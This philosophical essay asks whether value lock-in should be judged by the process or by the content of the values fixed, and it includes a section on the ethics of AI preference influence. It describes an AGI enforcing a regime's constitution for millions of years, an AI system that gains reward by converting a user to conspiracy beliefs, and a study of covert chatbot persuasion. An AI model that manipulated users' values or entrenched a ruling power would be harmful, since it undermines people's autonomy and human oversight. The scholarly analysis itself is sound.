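# Judging value lock-in by process or by content

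## What value lock-in is, and two tests for calling it bad

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those with power are very unlikely to leave a narrow range for a very long time. Some writers on the long-term future think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a government, a company or an alliance fix a society's values for far longer than any past regime managed. Lock-in need not be bad. Few people, for example, would object to a world in which slavery could never return. Anyone who calls a particular lock-in bad therefore has to say what is wrong with it, and the two obvious candidates are the way the values became fixed and the values themselves.

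### What counts as a lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines *global value lock-in* by comparing the values open to powerful actors before and after an event. Before the event, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The definition also covers shorter lock-ins if they last for millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

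The probabilities in this definition are the forecasts of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. The definition requires this observer's uncertainty to fall sharply, but the world can keep changing. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it the best definition he knows. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he gives the example that whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence could shape the long-run future, even if the winner's system of government later changes a great deal. He also points out that the definition has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how large the fall in uncertainty must be.

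Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on what somebody is able to do, and so on who counts as having which options. For example, a ruling council might have the power to repeal its founding creed, but its members might have been built never to want to. It is unclear whether that creed is impossible to change, but it will very probably survive, so it counts as locked in under the probabilistic definition.

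### How an AGI could enforce a constitution

Worries about lock-in lasting millions of years rest mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as a person. MacAskill describes the mechanism in four steps. Suppose one country, company or coalition dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last. First, it gives an AGI a thorough understanding of the constitution and the goal of enforcing it. Second, it gives the AGI the necessary powers. The AGI might run the country outright, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines and refer disputes to the AGI. Third, the dominant power stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that encode what a system has learned) in many places, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Fourth, because the enforcing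 machines will keep learning and might drift, it periodically reloads the original AGI and checks them against it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident that values could be stored for long periods, since digital error correction can make copying mistakes extremely rare. They are less sure that anyone can rule out every source of drift in a system that keeps learning, and their argument assumes that someone has already worked out how to give an AGI the intended goals. They think it fairly safe to say that a regime could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could halt technological and social progress. They answer the objection that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years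 by arguing that the usual causes of such failures need not persist, since foreign armies matter less to a world government and AGI systems need not die or join a coup.

A regime of this kind would not need to be visibly oppressive either. MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse it because its rulers would have designed them to, which would leave little reason to spy on them.

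### The gap in the definition and the two tests

Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish between two different cases. In one, a rash decision locks in one individual's best guess about how society should look. In the other, a thoughtful society remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to, because it has already reflected so much. The range of likely futures has narrowed in both cases, but most people would fear the first and might welcome the second.

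Their remarks suggest more than one standard for calling a lock-in bad. They warn against "locking in bad values", which is a complaint about content. They also warn against values that are "poorly chosen", which sounds more like a complaint about how the values were chosen. Finally, they favour institutions that resist every influence except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This concerns *revisability*, whether the people living under a set of values can still change them. MacAskill's remedy, which is to keep the world's values open to revision, starts from the same concern.

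The two tests can be put as follows.

*The process test:* a lock-in is bad when, and because, the values became fixed by force, deception, manipulation or exclusion.

*The content test:* a lock-in is bad when, and because, the values that became fixed are bad.

The two tests differ in why lock-in counts as bad. Someone who objects to conquerors only because they usually have bad values is applying the content test and treating the conquest as evidence of those values. Someone who holds the process test thinks the conquest would be objectionable even if the conqueror's values were excellent.

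A process without these faults is a *legitimate process*, meaning a way of settling values that the people subject to it have no sound complaint against. Philosophers usually say that it needs consent, inclusion and open argument. Inclusion raises the *inclusion question* of who must have a say before a process counts as legitimate. Without an answer for children, foreigners and perhaps people not yet born, nobody can tell whether a process left out anyone who should have had a say.

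Process and content can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations.

| Process | Values | Example | Bad according to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Good | After long and open debate among everyone, humanity makes basic human rights permanent | Neither test |
| Legitimate | Bad | After equally open debate, everyone agrees to a permanent ban on science and philosophy | The content test only |
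| Illegitimate | Good | A general seizes power and imposes a permanent charter of basic human rights | The process test only |
| Illegitimate | Bad | Stalin copies his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies (MacAskill's example) | Both tests |

Cases like the immortal Stalin, which come to mind first, don't help us choose between the tests because they fail both. The ban on inquiry and the general's charter are more informative. Someone who is untroubled by the general as long as his charter is good accepts the content test. Someone who thinks the ban is foolish but wrongs nobody leans towards the process test. Many people will want to object to both cases, and they need a view that gives some weight to each test.

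### The same choice in theories of justice

Philosophers have debated a similar choice about the distribution of property. *Distributive Justice* (Nozick, 1974) divides principles of justice into historical and end-state principles. Applying an end-state principle requires knowing only who has what. For example, a utilitarian who compares sums of happiness would consider a world in which Ann has ten units and Ben has five exactly as just as one in which Ben has ten and Ann has five. Applying a historical principle also requires knowing how people got what they have. Nozick's own theory is historical: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

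He compares just steps with valid steps in logic, but says the comparison has a limit. A conclusion is true if somebody *could* have validly deduced it from true premises, but the fact that a distribution could have come about by just steps does not make it just. For example, a thief does not own what he stole merely because his victims could have given it to him.

The process test is a historical principle applied to values, and the content test is an end-state principle. If two civilisations had identical constitutions, but one had arrived at the text through argument and the other had received it from a conqueror, they would be equally good or bad by the content test.

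A difficulty in Nozick's theory also applies to the process test. Just steps guarantee a just result only if the starting point was just, and he grants that theft, fraud and enslavement have shaped what people now own. He says he knows of no thorough treatment of how far back one must go to put this right. The history of values is at least as tangled. Delegates to even the fairest constitutional convention imaginable would bring convictions that their ancestors adopted from conquerors and missionaries, and a defender of the process test has to say whether that spoils the result.

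Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, approaches the matter by asking how a procedure is related to a right result. He describes three possibilities:

- *Perfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure sure to reach it. Several people want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last piece, and so has every reason to cut evenly.
- *Imperfect procedural justice* has the standard but no such guarantee. A criminal trial ought to convict the guilty and only the guilty, yet a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person.
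- *Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard at all. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the division of the cash at the end is fair, whatever it turns out to be.

Two people who both say that process matters may mean different things. One may believe that there are right answers about values and that open debate tends to find them. For that person, debate is like a trial, valuable for what it finds, and even a well-run debate can end in bad values. A lock-in would then leave very little chance of correcting the mistake, whereas a wrongly convicted prisoner may at least appeal. The other person may think that debate about values is like a series of fair bets, so that nobody can object to the result once everybody has had a fair say. Only this second person fully accepts the process test. Rawls does not go quite so far even about income and wealth, where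 he wants the outcome to be just whatever it is, "at least so long as it is within a certain range".

Rawls also attaches two conditions to pure procedural justice. The background must be fair, which for the distribution of income and wealth means a just constitution and just economic institutions. People must also actually carry out the procedure, since almost any distribution could have resulted from some series of fair bets. This second condition repeats Nozick's point about the thief, and it matters for machine-run constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AGI could store enough about an institution's founders to predict what they would have thought of new problems. If Rawls's second condition also applies to values, a prediction that people would have agreed to something cannot replace their agreement.

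### Procedural and substantive accounts of legitimacy

The debate on political legitimacy, the quality that makes a government's power rightful, divides in a similar way. *Procedural* accounts are concerned with how a government decides, and *substantive* accounts with what it decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) gives Richard Arneson and Steven Wall as examples of philosophers who judge institutions by their results. They hold that legitimacy depends on how closely a society approaches an ideal egalitarian distribution, so they would accept unequal political power if it brought society closer to that ideal. Pure proceduralists hold that a democratic decision is legitimate because the right kind of process produced it. They argue mainly that people will never share a standard for judging outcomes, so only a fair way of resolving their disputes can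 make the result legitimate for all of them.

David Estlund replies that flipping a coin is fair too, so if fairness were all that mattered, there would be no reason to prefer a vote to a coin flip. Proceduralists answer that democracy is fair in a special way, because it publicly treats people as equals. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on equality, a value that somebody might dispute.

Many philosophers hold mixed views, and on one common reading John Locke was an early example. Locke thought political authority is legitimate only if the people subject to it have consented, which is a historical requirement. But he also thought a government that suspends the natural law is illegitimate even if its people consented. David Hume objected that almost every actual state began in violence. If Hume was right, a strict process test would count against the values of nearly every state in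 history, including decent ones, and so would give little help in telling them apart.

Peter (2020), in *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, argues that disputes about the relative weight of procedure and substance tend to overlook whether legitimacy comes from people's will, from beliefs or from facts. People on the same side of the first dispute can disagree about this. For example, one proceduralist may defend voting because the people have chosen it, another because it is in fact the right way to decide.

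### The charge of partisanship

The usual objection to the content test is that it is partisan. People disagree about which values are bad, and anyone who applies the test has to rely on their own values. For example, a devout believer and a secular liberal would want to prevent very different lock-ins.

Some philosophers, called perfectionists, are not persuaded by this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, they think the state may promote good ways of life even where citizens disagree about what is good. Disagreement does not show that all sides are equally right, and a government that gives its citizens sound reasons for its view arguably treats them with respect. This is a serious position in ordinary politics, partly because the next government can undo a mistake, but it is harder to accept when the mistake would last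 for a million years.

One can apply the process test without saying whose values are better, so it seems to avoid that quarrel. The objection is that the test is itself partisan, because consent, inclusion and open argument are values that liberals prize. Somebody who believes that scripture or the elders have already settled how to live has no obvious reason to consider a free debate followed by a vote neutral. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, does not question that Rawls's rule against appealing to religious authority in political argument is attractive, but he calls such restrictions "an inescapably liberal idea".

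Thomas Nagel made a similar charge against Rawls's original position, in which imaginary parties choose principles of justice without knowing their own idea of a good life. Nagel thought it favoured people for whom the best life is pursuing their own path unimpeded. Rawls's defence, according to *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, is that the parties need only an interest in developing two capacities, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and that this doesn't assume any moral or religious doctrine is true. A monk who has vowed obedience might still wonder why his capacity to form a view of the good should matter so much.

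Whether the charge succeeds depends on what "neutral" means. A rule is *neutral in aim* if its makers do not intend it to favour any way of life, and *neutral in effect* if it leaves no way of life worse placed than another. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* defines both terms for state policies. A state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of effect when its policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to some suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference for rival conceptions.

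One of Patten's examples shows how much these can differ. A town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many people want softball and only a handful want cricket. The town may have no wish to favour either game, and everyone has the same right to sign up, but the cricketers will never have enough players for a match.

Patten finds both ideas inadequate. A neutral intention is too easy to have, because a government could establish the majority's religion purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion on whether the religion is true, and most people would still call the policy biased. Neutrality of effect is too hard to achieve, since even basic liberties put dull and unpopular ways of life at a disadvantage. Those ways of life would keep more followers if the law forbade people to leave them. If the process test has to be neutral in effect, it will fail, but so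 will nearly every other rule. Klosko says that Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory.

Patten avoids this problem by deriving the state's duty to be neutral from a more basic value, which he openly calls liberal. That value is a fair opportunity for each person to pursue the life he or she actually believes in. In his view, the state owes no neutrality to creeds that would deny others the same opportunity. A defender of the process test could likewise admit that the test rests on a liberal value, but people who reject that value can then make the same complaint about the process test that others make about the content test.

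## Three people who come to love jazz: judging a change of values by how it happened

The process test is easier to examine in one person than in a whole civilisation. In *1. Premise one*, part of a series on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people want), Nora Ammann (2023) starts from the claim that human values are malleable. She then argues that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they happen. Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

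Jazz bores Daniel, and he falls asleep when a friend who loves it takes him to a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, but gradually the music starts to sound different to him, and in the end he loves it as much as his friend does.

Elsa doesn't care for jazz either, but she joins a cult that venerates it. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make all its members love jazz, and Elsa comes to love it too.

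Finley has no opinion about jazz. A video site's recommendation algorithm, which picks what to show next, keeps offering Finley videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

All three people now love jazz, so their new values get the same result on the content test. Most people would still say that something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. If they are right, the problem must be in the process that changed Elsa's values.

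Another of Ammann's reasons for looking at the process is that a change of values also changes the standard for judging it. The old Daniel would have called several weeks of jazz a waste of time, while the new Daniel thinks he spent them well. There is no obvious reason to prefer one Daniel's opinion to the other's, but anyone can ask how the change came about. This argument is convincing for tastes in music but much less so for cruelty. If Daniel had patiently taught himself to enjoy tormenting animals, most people would call that a change for the worse, even though the new Daniel approved of it. The process test suits jazz because, as with Rawls's fair bets, there is no right answer independent of the process.

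A defender of the content test might add that Elsa's case involves more than jazz, since the cult also drugged her and made her dependent on it. If she leaves, recovers, and still loves jazz, the cult still wronged her, but hardly anyone would want to cure her of the music. So whether somebody wronged Elsa is a separate question from whether the love of jazz is now her own. The second question is easier to answer because she is free to lose interest in jazz, and people living under a lock-in may not have that freedom.

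### Self-determination and the ability to change course

Ammann proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. He also had his own reason for continuing, of the kind the philosopher Agnes Callard calls *proleptic*, because it rested on a value he still only partly grasped. Elsa may have gone to her first few meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses and undermined her ability to stop.

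Ammann concludes that Finley's case is partly legitimate and partly not. Nobody forced Finley to watch anything, and Finley could have closed the site. But Finley had no idea beforehand that jazz might be worth loving and took little active part in the change. The company probably designed the algorithm to make money rather than to broaden people's horizons, and such sites can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and reflect. Ammann grants that self-determination can't be the only test of whether a change of values is legitimate.

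Finley's case is hard to judge by Ammann's two-part mark because Finley did not start the change but could probably have stopped it. If starting the change oneself were essential, many ordinary values would fail, including most of those people get from their upbringing or a chance friendship. If only the ability to stop it matters, the verdict depends on facts about the site, such as how hard its users find it to leave.

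A puzzle that circulates among writers on AI suggests that the ability to stop isn't enough either, because a person may no longer want to use it. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him one per cent more willing to murder. He reasons that one per cent is harmless and that he could do a lot of good with the money. After taking the pill, he receives the same offer again and finds it slightly easier to accept. He decides freely every time and could always refuse, but he may well end up a murderer.

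### The peace button

Suppose a button could instantly make everyone in the world peaceful. On Ammann's account, nobody may press it unless it somehow comes with a process that makes the change legitimate for each person affected. She accepts this and admits that her standard is in one sense unambitious, because it will sometimes rule out changes that would be good from many points of view.

One objection is that some changes are worth making even though nobody can stop them halfway, just as it can be sensible to cross a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Perhaps it is enough that people approve now and would still approve if they knew more and had thought longer. Ammann replies that there may be no single better-informed self, and that even if there were, nobody knows what it would approve. She also fears that giving up on legitimacy would risk outcomes far worse than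 losing a few good changes.

Not pressing the button does more harm than this suggests. Wars continue and people die in them, and most of the dead never agreed to that either. The warlike values that the button would remove also came partly from propaganda and forced service. Leaving those values alone protects the results of earlier illegitimate changes, which is Nozick's problem of the unjust starting point again.

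Ammann's last reason is about consequences: legitimacy matters as a safeguard, like a court's rules of evidence. Someone persuaded only by this reason might press the button if the risks were low enough, but a strict defender of the process test never would.

### Lock-in within one person

Blocking a legitimate change can be as wrong as causing an illegitimate one. The abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, lists both as problems that AI developers must address. A society that stopped people like Daniel from exploring unfamiliar music would restrict their freedom even if it did not change their existing values. Ammann supports this partly with John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep room to change their minds.

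She also adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to describe how this room can shrink without anyone forbidding anything. People attend to what they value, so when they replace a rich value with a simple measure, they stop noticing what the measure leaves out. They then lose the experiences that might have led them to correct it. A school that pursues good grades may gradually forget about curiosity. A human recruiter may read an unusual application and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of person, but an AI system that sorts applications strictly by the firm's existing criteria will never prompt that thought.

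Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had meanwhile studied a mathematical version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alignment methods at the time usually represented what a person wants by a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues used several, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and let the AI's actions move the person from one state to another.

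In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his original state of mind, Bob doesn't want to see them, and would not want to see them even if he became a believer. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a believer who always wants more. Write θₜ for Bob's state of mind at step *t*, and *R*(*a*ₜ; θₜ) for the score he then gives to the system's action *a*ₜ. A designer might reasonably tell the system to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he goes along:

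Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ; θₜ)

The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob hates it, but every later one scores +100 because the converted Bob does the scoring. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total score by converting him.

The designer might instead have the system learn Bob's preferences once, at the start, and score everything by those:

Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ; θ₀)

This protects the original Bob. But if the system learns his preferences after he has become a believer, it will do best by keeping him one, and it will draw him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because as a believer he will ask to stay one. This is value lock-in in one person, and it can happen without anyone wanting Bob to be a conspiracy theorist.

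Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can reach the opposite verdict on the example when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The same numbers might describe a pupil who hates music lessons at first and is later glad of them. So knowing what someone wanted before and after a change is not enough to judge whether the change was legitimate. This supports Ammann's view that one must look at how the change happened, but it does not establish what to look for.

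They compared eight possible objectives for such a system, and each either encouraged influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could be in. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. This objective would also rule out the peace button for anyone who now values war.

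### When a person's values are their own

Bob the believer is content with his beliefs, and Elsa is probably content with jazz. Anyone who says that something is still wrong needs an account of *autonomy*, which means governing one's life by one's own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides theories of autonomy into procedural and substantive ones, much as philosophers divide theories of legitimacy.

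On a *procedural* account, a person's values are their own if they have endorsed them, or would endorse them, after the right kind of reflection. It doesn't matter what the values are. According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, an autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or a sinner. Part of the account's appeal is that it separates governing oneself from governing oneself well, and so protects people with odd or foolish values from officials who think they know better.

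But reflection also has causes. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if they wholeheartedly identify with it. Critics replied that a skilled hypnotist could implant both the desire and the identification. John Christman therefore added the condition that the person would not feel alienated from the desire if they considered how it developed. Elsa might well be appalled to learn what the drugs had done to her. But a thorough cult would also have taught her to be grateful for them, so she would look back on her conversion with approval.

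Paul Benson raised this difficulty with a more ordinary case. An eighteen-year-old student does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her looks so deeply that she would probably not have resisted it even if she had watched it take hold. Susan Wolf's example is more extreme. JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up admiring his father and wholeheartedly shares his values. Asking JoJo to reflect on his upbringing will not help much, because he will judge it by the standards it gave him. Asking him to reflect on those standards raises the same problem, and so on without end.

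To stop the regress, Dworkin required what he called procedural independence. Knutzen (2020) explains in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* that this means people must reflect free from influences such as coercion and manipulation. The process test already requires something close to this. The requirement helps with Elsa and the hypnotist's victim, but somebody still has to decide which influences count as manipulation. Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that nobody can do this without making value judgements. For example, a music teacher who praises a nervous pupil and a cult leader who praises a nervous recruit may use the same words and have the same effect. Anyone who calls only one of them a manipulator is relying on a view about what people may properly do to each other.

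### The deferential housewife

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented a case that makes the problem harder because it involves no hypnotist, cult or tyrant. Daventry (2020) quotes it at length in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*. A woman devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to another city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She readily agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She is happy and proud to do it, and says nobody is trampling on her rights.

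Many readers feel that her life is not really her own, even though she seems to pass every procedural test. She endorses her values wholeheartedly, she has heard the arguments against them, and nothing in Hill's description suggests that she would be horrified to learn where they came from. She also seems to do well by Ammann's standard, since nobody is stopping her from changing course.

Defenders of procedural accounts have several replies. Marilyn Friedman accepts that such a woman is autonomous if deference reflects what she cares about most deeply, but considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This ranking is hard to reconcile with neutrality about content. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* is more consistent. It proposes examining the conditions of a woman's choices in her past, present and future, without ruling out any particular choice.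 An investigator would then ask what alternatives she had as a girl and whether she could still leave in ten years. For Andrea Westlund, autonomy depends on whether a person is prepared to answer to others for her commitments. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, and counts as autonomous only the one who will listen and respond to criticism, even if no critic ever convinces her.

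These replies make the procedural account stricter, but a sufficiently thoughtful housewife could still satisfy it. Defenders of *substantive* accounts conclude that autonomy must have some values built into it. Knutzen uses Adam and Eve to illustrate two ways of doing this. A *direct* constraint rules out particular choices, so Adam and Eve are autonomous only as long as they don't eat from one particular tree. An *indirect* constraint allows any choice but requires the chooser to have certain attitudes or abilities, such as self-respect or the ability to recognise good reasons.

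Hill thinks the housewife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Natalie Stoljar thinks false ideas about womanhood motivate her. Knutzen argues for an indirect constraint, partly on the ground that procedural accounts treat facts and values differently for no good reason. If the housewife obeyed her husband only because she falsely believed he would otherwise fall ill, most people would doubt that her obedience was fully her own choice. Knutzen thinks being unable to see what is really valuable can also undermine a choice.

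A direct constraint would turn the process test into a content test. An inspector could read a society's constitution, find that it subordinated women, and conclude without meeting any citizens that nobody could autonomously have agreed to it. Indirect constraints are less crude, because the inspector would at least have to find out what the citizens were like. But somebody still has to decide which reasons are good, and people who disagree about values will disagree about that too.

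### The charge of disrespect

Friedman, Christman and others object that substantive accounts are disrespectful because they imply that a woman's views are not really hers, even when she has thought about her life. Christman compares this to silencing her. Friedman worries that a demanding standard of autonomy will lead people to regard many others as "failures at personhood". Such standards have a poor history in Western culture, where people have associated autonomy mainly with successful white men.

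Daventry argues that this objection doesn't give a reason to prefer a procedural account. It may be disrespectful to deny that people are autonomous when they are, but the two sides disagree about whether the housewife is autonomous. To avoid arguing in a circle, the critics need to identify people whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous before settling what autonomy is. They tend to choose oppressed people who can reflect on their lives and consider themselves self-guiding. Daventry replies that philosophers don't reason this way elsewhere. If a woman meets a utilitarian's standard of morality, someone with a different theory may still judge that she acted wrongly, and nobody calls that second theory disrespectful as a result.

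The critics might say that calling a woman non-autonomous gives others permission to interfere in her life, or implies that she is less than a full person. Daventry considers and rejects several suggestions like these. She seems right that an account of autonomy can't be false merely because its verdicts are unwelcome. But interference is still a serious worry in politics. A reformer who can say that a whole people's endorsement of their way of life doesn't count has a ready excuse for overruling them, and a procedural account makes that excuse harder to use.

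Freyenhagen thinks both sides are asking the wrong question. He distinguishes three things an account of autonomy might be neutral about: what people choose, their reasons for choosing it, and the abilities they need to choose. He argues that no account can be neutral about all three. Even a demand for consistency favours one norm over others, and a religious convert may reasonably be inconsistent with their former self. Procedures also contain values. Voting systems, for instance, differ in whether they favour decisive results or a parliament that closely matches the votes.

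If every account contains values, the question is whether reasonable people could accept them. Freyenhagen uses "reasonable people" to mean, roughly, those who are willing to be convinced by argument, even if they still disagree after long and free discussion. On this view, some direct constraints are harmless. For example, German law voids any agreement in which workers sign away their right to form a union. This rules out a choice because of its content, but people with very different outlooks may be able to accept the law. Far fewer people would accept a rule declaring that nobody can autonomously choose to be a deferential housewife, since many religious traditionalists would object.

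This is a better question than whether an account is free of values, since none is. But it is still open to the charge of partisanship, and Freyenhagen presents his argument only as a criticism of liberalism from within. He also says that the answer depends on a society's political culture, and notes that positions on slavery and women that once seemed beyond dispute now look unreasonable. That dependence is a particular problem for lock-in, because powerful actors who could shape a society's culture could also shape what its members find acceptable, and beings designed to endorse their rulers would presumably find their rulers' standards reasonable.

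### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

The worst methods of changing people's values are not always the most powerful, though the cult in Ammann's example is effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a hidden method of persuasion with an open one and found that the open one had more effect.

They recruited registered voters in three American states and had them use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, so that the voters would get used to it and trust it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for a further eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified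 chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their position.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift is too small to tell apart from no effect. One reason is that four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. But even among the people the covert arguments did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate that they shifted views by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

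The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The open conversation contained far more argument (a median of 212 words about basic income, compared with 54 in a covert one), and the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can evidently persuade people who are already discussing the subject. A company could also go further than the researchers did, for example by training a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it.

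Even so, the result matters for the process test because it shows that the worse process need not have the larger effect. Someone who objects to covert persuasion only because it is so powerful should worry more about the open conversation in this case. Someone who accepts the process test can still object to the covert campaign because it gave people no fair chance to recognise the arguments as an attempt to persuade them. Some of them sensed it anyway, as Velez and colleagues found that the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

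The same result creates a difficulty for proposals to limit AI influence by its size. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should govern how AI systems shape people's preferences, rather than only satisfy the preferences that people already have. One of the limits proposed in the July 2026 version works like a budget. Designers estimate how far a person's preferences have moved from where they would have been under some baseline, then cap the total movement over a period and the movement in any single step. By that measure alone, the covert campaign would pass more easily than the open conversation. Kanwal and Tran also want people to be able to endorse the changes on reflection, but that condition faces the regress described above.

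Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the problem in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users handing over their moral judgements to the chatbot, which could lead them to judge by values that were not their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and they detected no instance of a user actually coming to make moral judgements at odds with their own values.

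Sharma and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that it never happens. Their method relied on signs such as a user later expressing regret, and a user whom the chatbot had completely won over would have nothing to regret. It would also have missed the deferential housewife. They therefore mainly measured the potential for harm, which meant deciding in advance which kinds of reliance are worrying. They rate a conversation as severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, as when someone says that they trust only its ethical guidance. They add that deference is not harmful in itself, and they hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, though a devout person who has always left such questions to a priest might disagree.

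## Indoctrination: is it the method or the doctrine?

A devout adult who leaves moral questions to a priest probably learned to do so as a child. Whether that counts against the adult's values depends partly on whether the childhood lessons were education or indoctrination. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about how to tell the two apart. Some look at how a teacher teaches, which is in effect the process test, and others look at what the teacher teaches, which is in effect the content test.

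Lang (2007) reports in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* that "indoctrination" was a synonym for "education" until a decade or two into the twentieth century. In 1909 the American educationist Ellwood Cubberley wanted schools to "implant" Anglo-Saxon ideas of righteousness and law in the children of immigrants. The philosopher John Dewey and other members of the Progressive education movement objected to implanting ideas in children at all. Dewey thought a totalitarian society must indoctrinate to survive, but a democracy can't survive that way because its citizens need judgement, which nobody acquires by having it imposed on them. In 1964 John Wilson wrote that for most people the word stood for something pernicious, "though we are not quite sure what".

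Philosophers have since proposed four marks of indoctrination:

- *Content:* the teacher teaches doctrines, or beliefs that lack rational support.
- *Method:* the teacher gets pupils to believe something without letting them weigh the reasons.
- *Intention:* the teacher means pupils to hold a belief whatever the evidence.
- *Outcome:* the pupils end up holding their beliefs in a way that is closed to evidence.

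### Doctrines and religious schools

Wilson thought the deciding question was whether the beliefs taught were rational. Many later writers took religious teachings as the obvious example of beliefs that were not. Antony Flew wrote in 1967 that Roman Catholic schools ran "the most widespread programme of indoctrination", since they were kept separate in order to inculcate the Church's doctrines. He also argued that nobody would naturally say a teacher indoctrinates children with the multiplication tables, however mindless the drill, because the tables are not a doctrine.

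The Catholic educator W. I. McGucken had already accepted the charge of indoctrination in 1937. He wrote that schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table, love of country and the principles of chemistry, and that nobody objects. He saw no reason to apologise for indoctrinating them about God, a subject he thought far more important.

Judging indoctrination by its content requires a definition of "doctrine", and Flew could not find one that satisfied him. He suggested that doctrines are beliefs that are false or not known to be true. J. P. White replied with a counterexample, the statement that Mr Gladstone sneezed ten times on 10 August 1886. Nobody knows whether this is true, but it is hardly a doctrine.

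*Indoctrination in education* (Peterson, 2008) adds that a teacher can teach a doctrine without indoctrinating anybody. One teacher presents the infallibility of the Pope as beyond question and accepts only objections that stay within Catholic belief. Another explains what the belief means to Catholics and to others, and why some people hold it and others don't. Both lessons cover the same doctrine, but only the first teacher is trying to make pupils believe it. Anyone who objects only to the first teacher is judging by intention or method as well as content.

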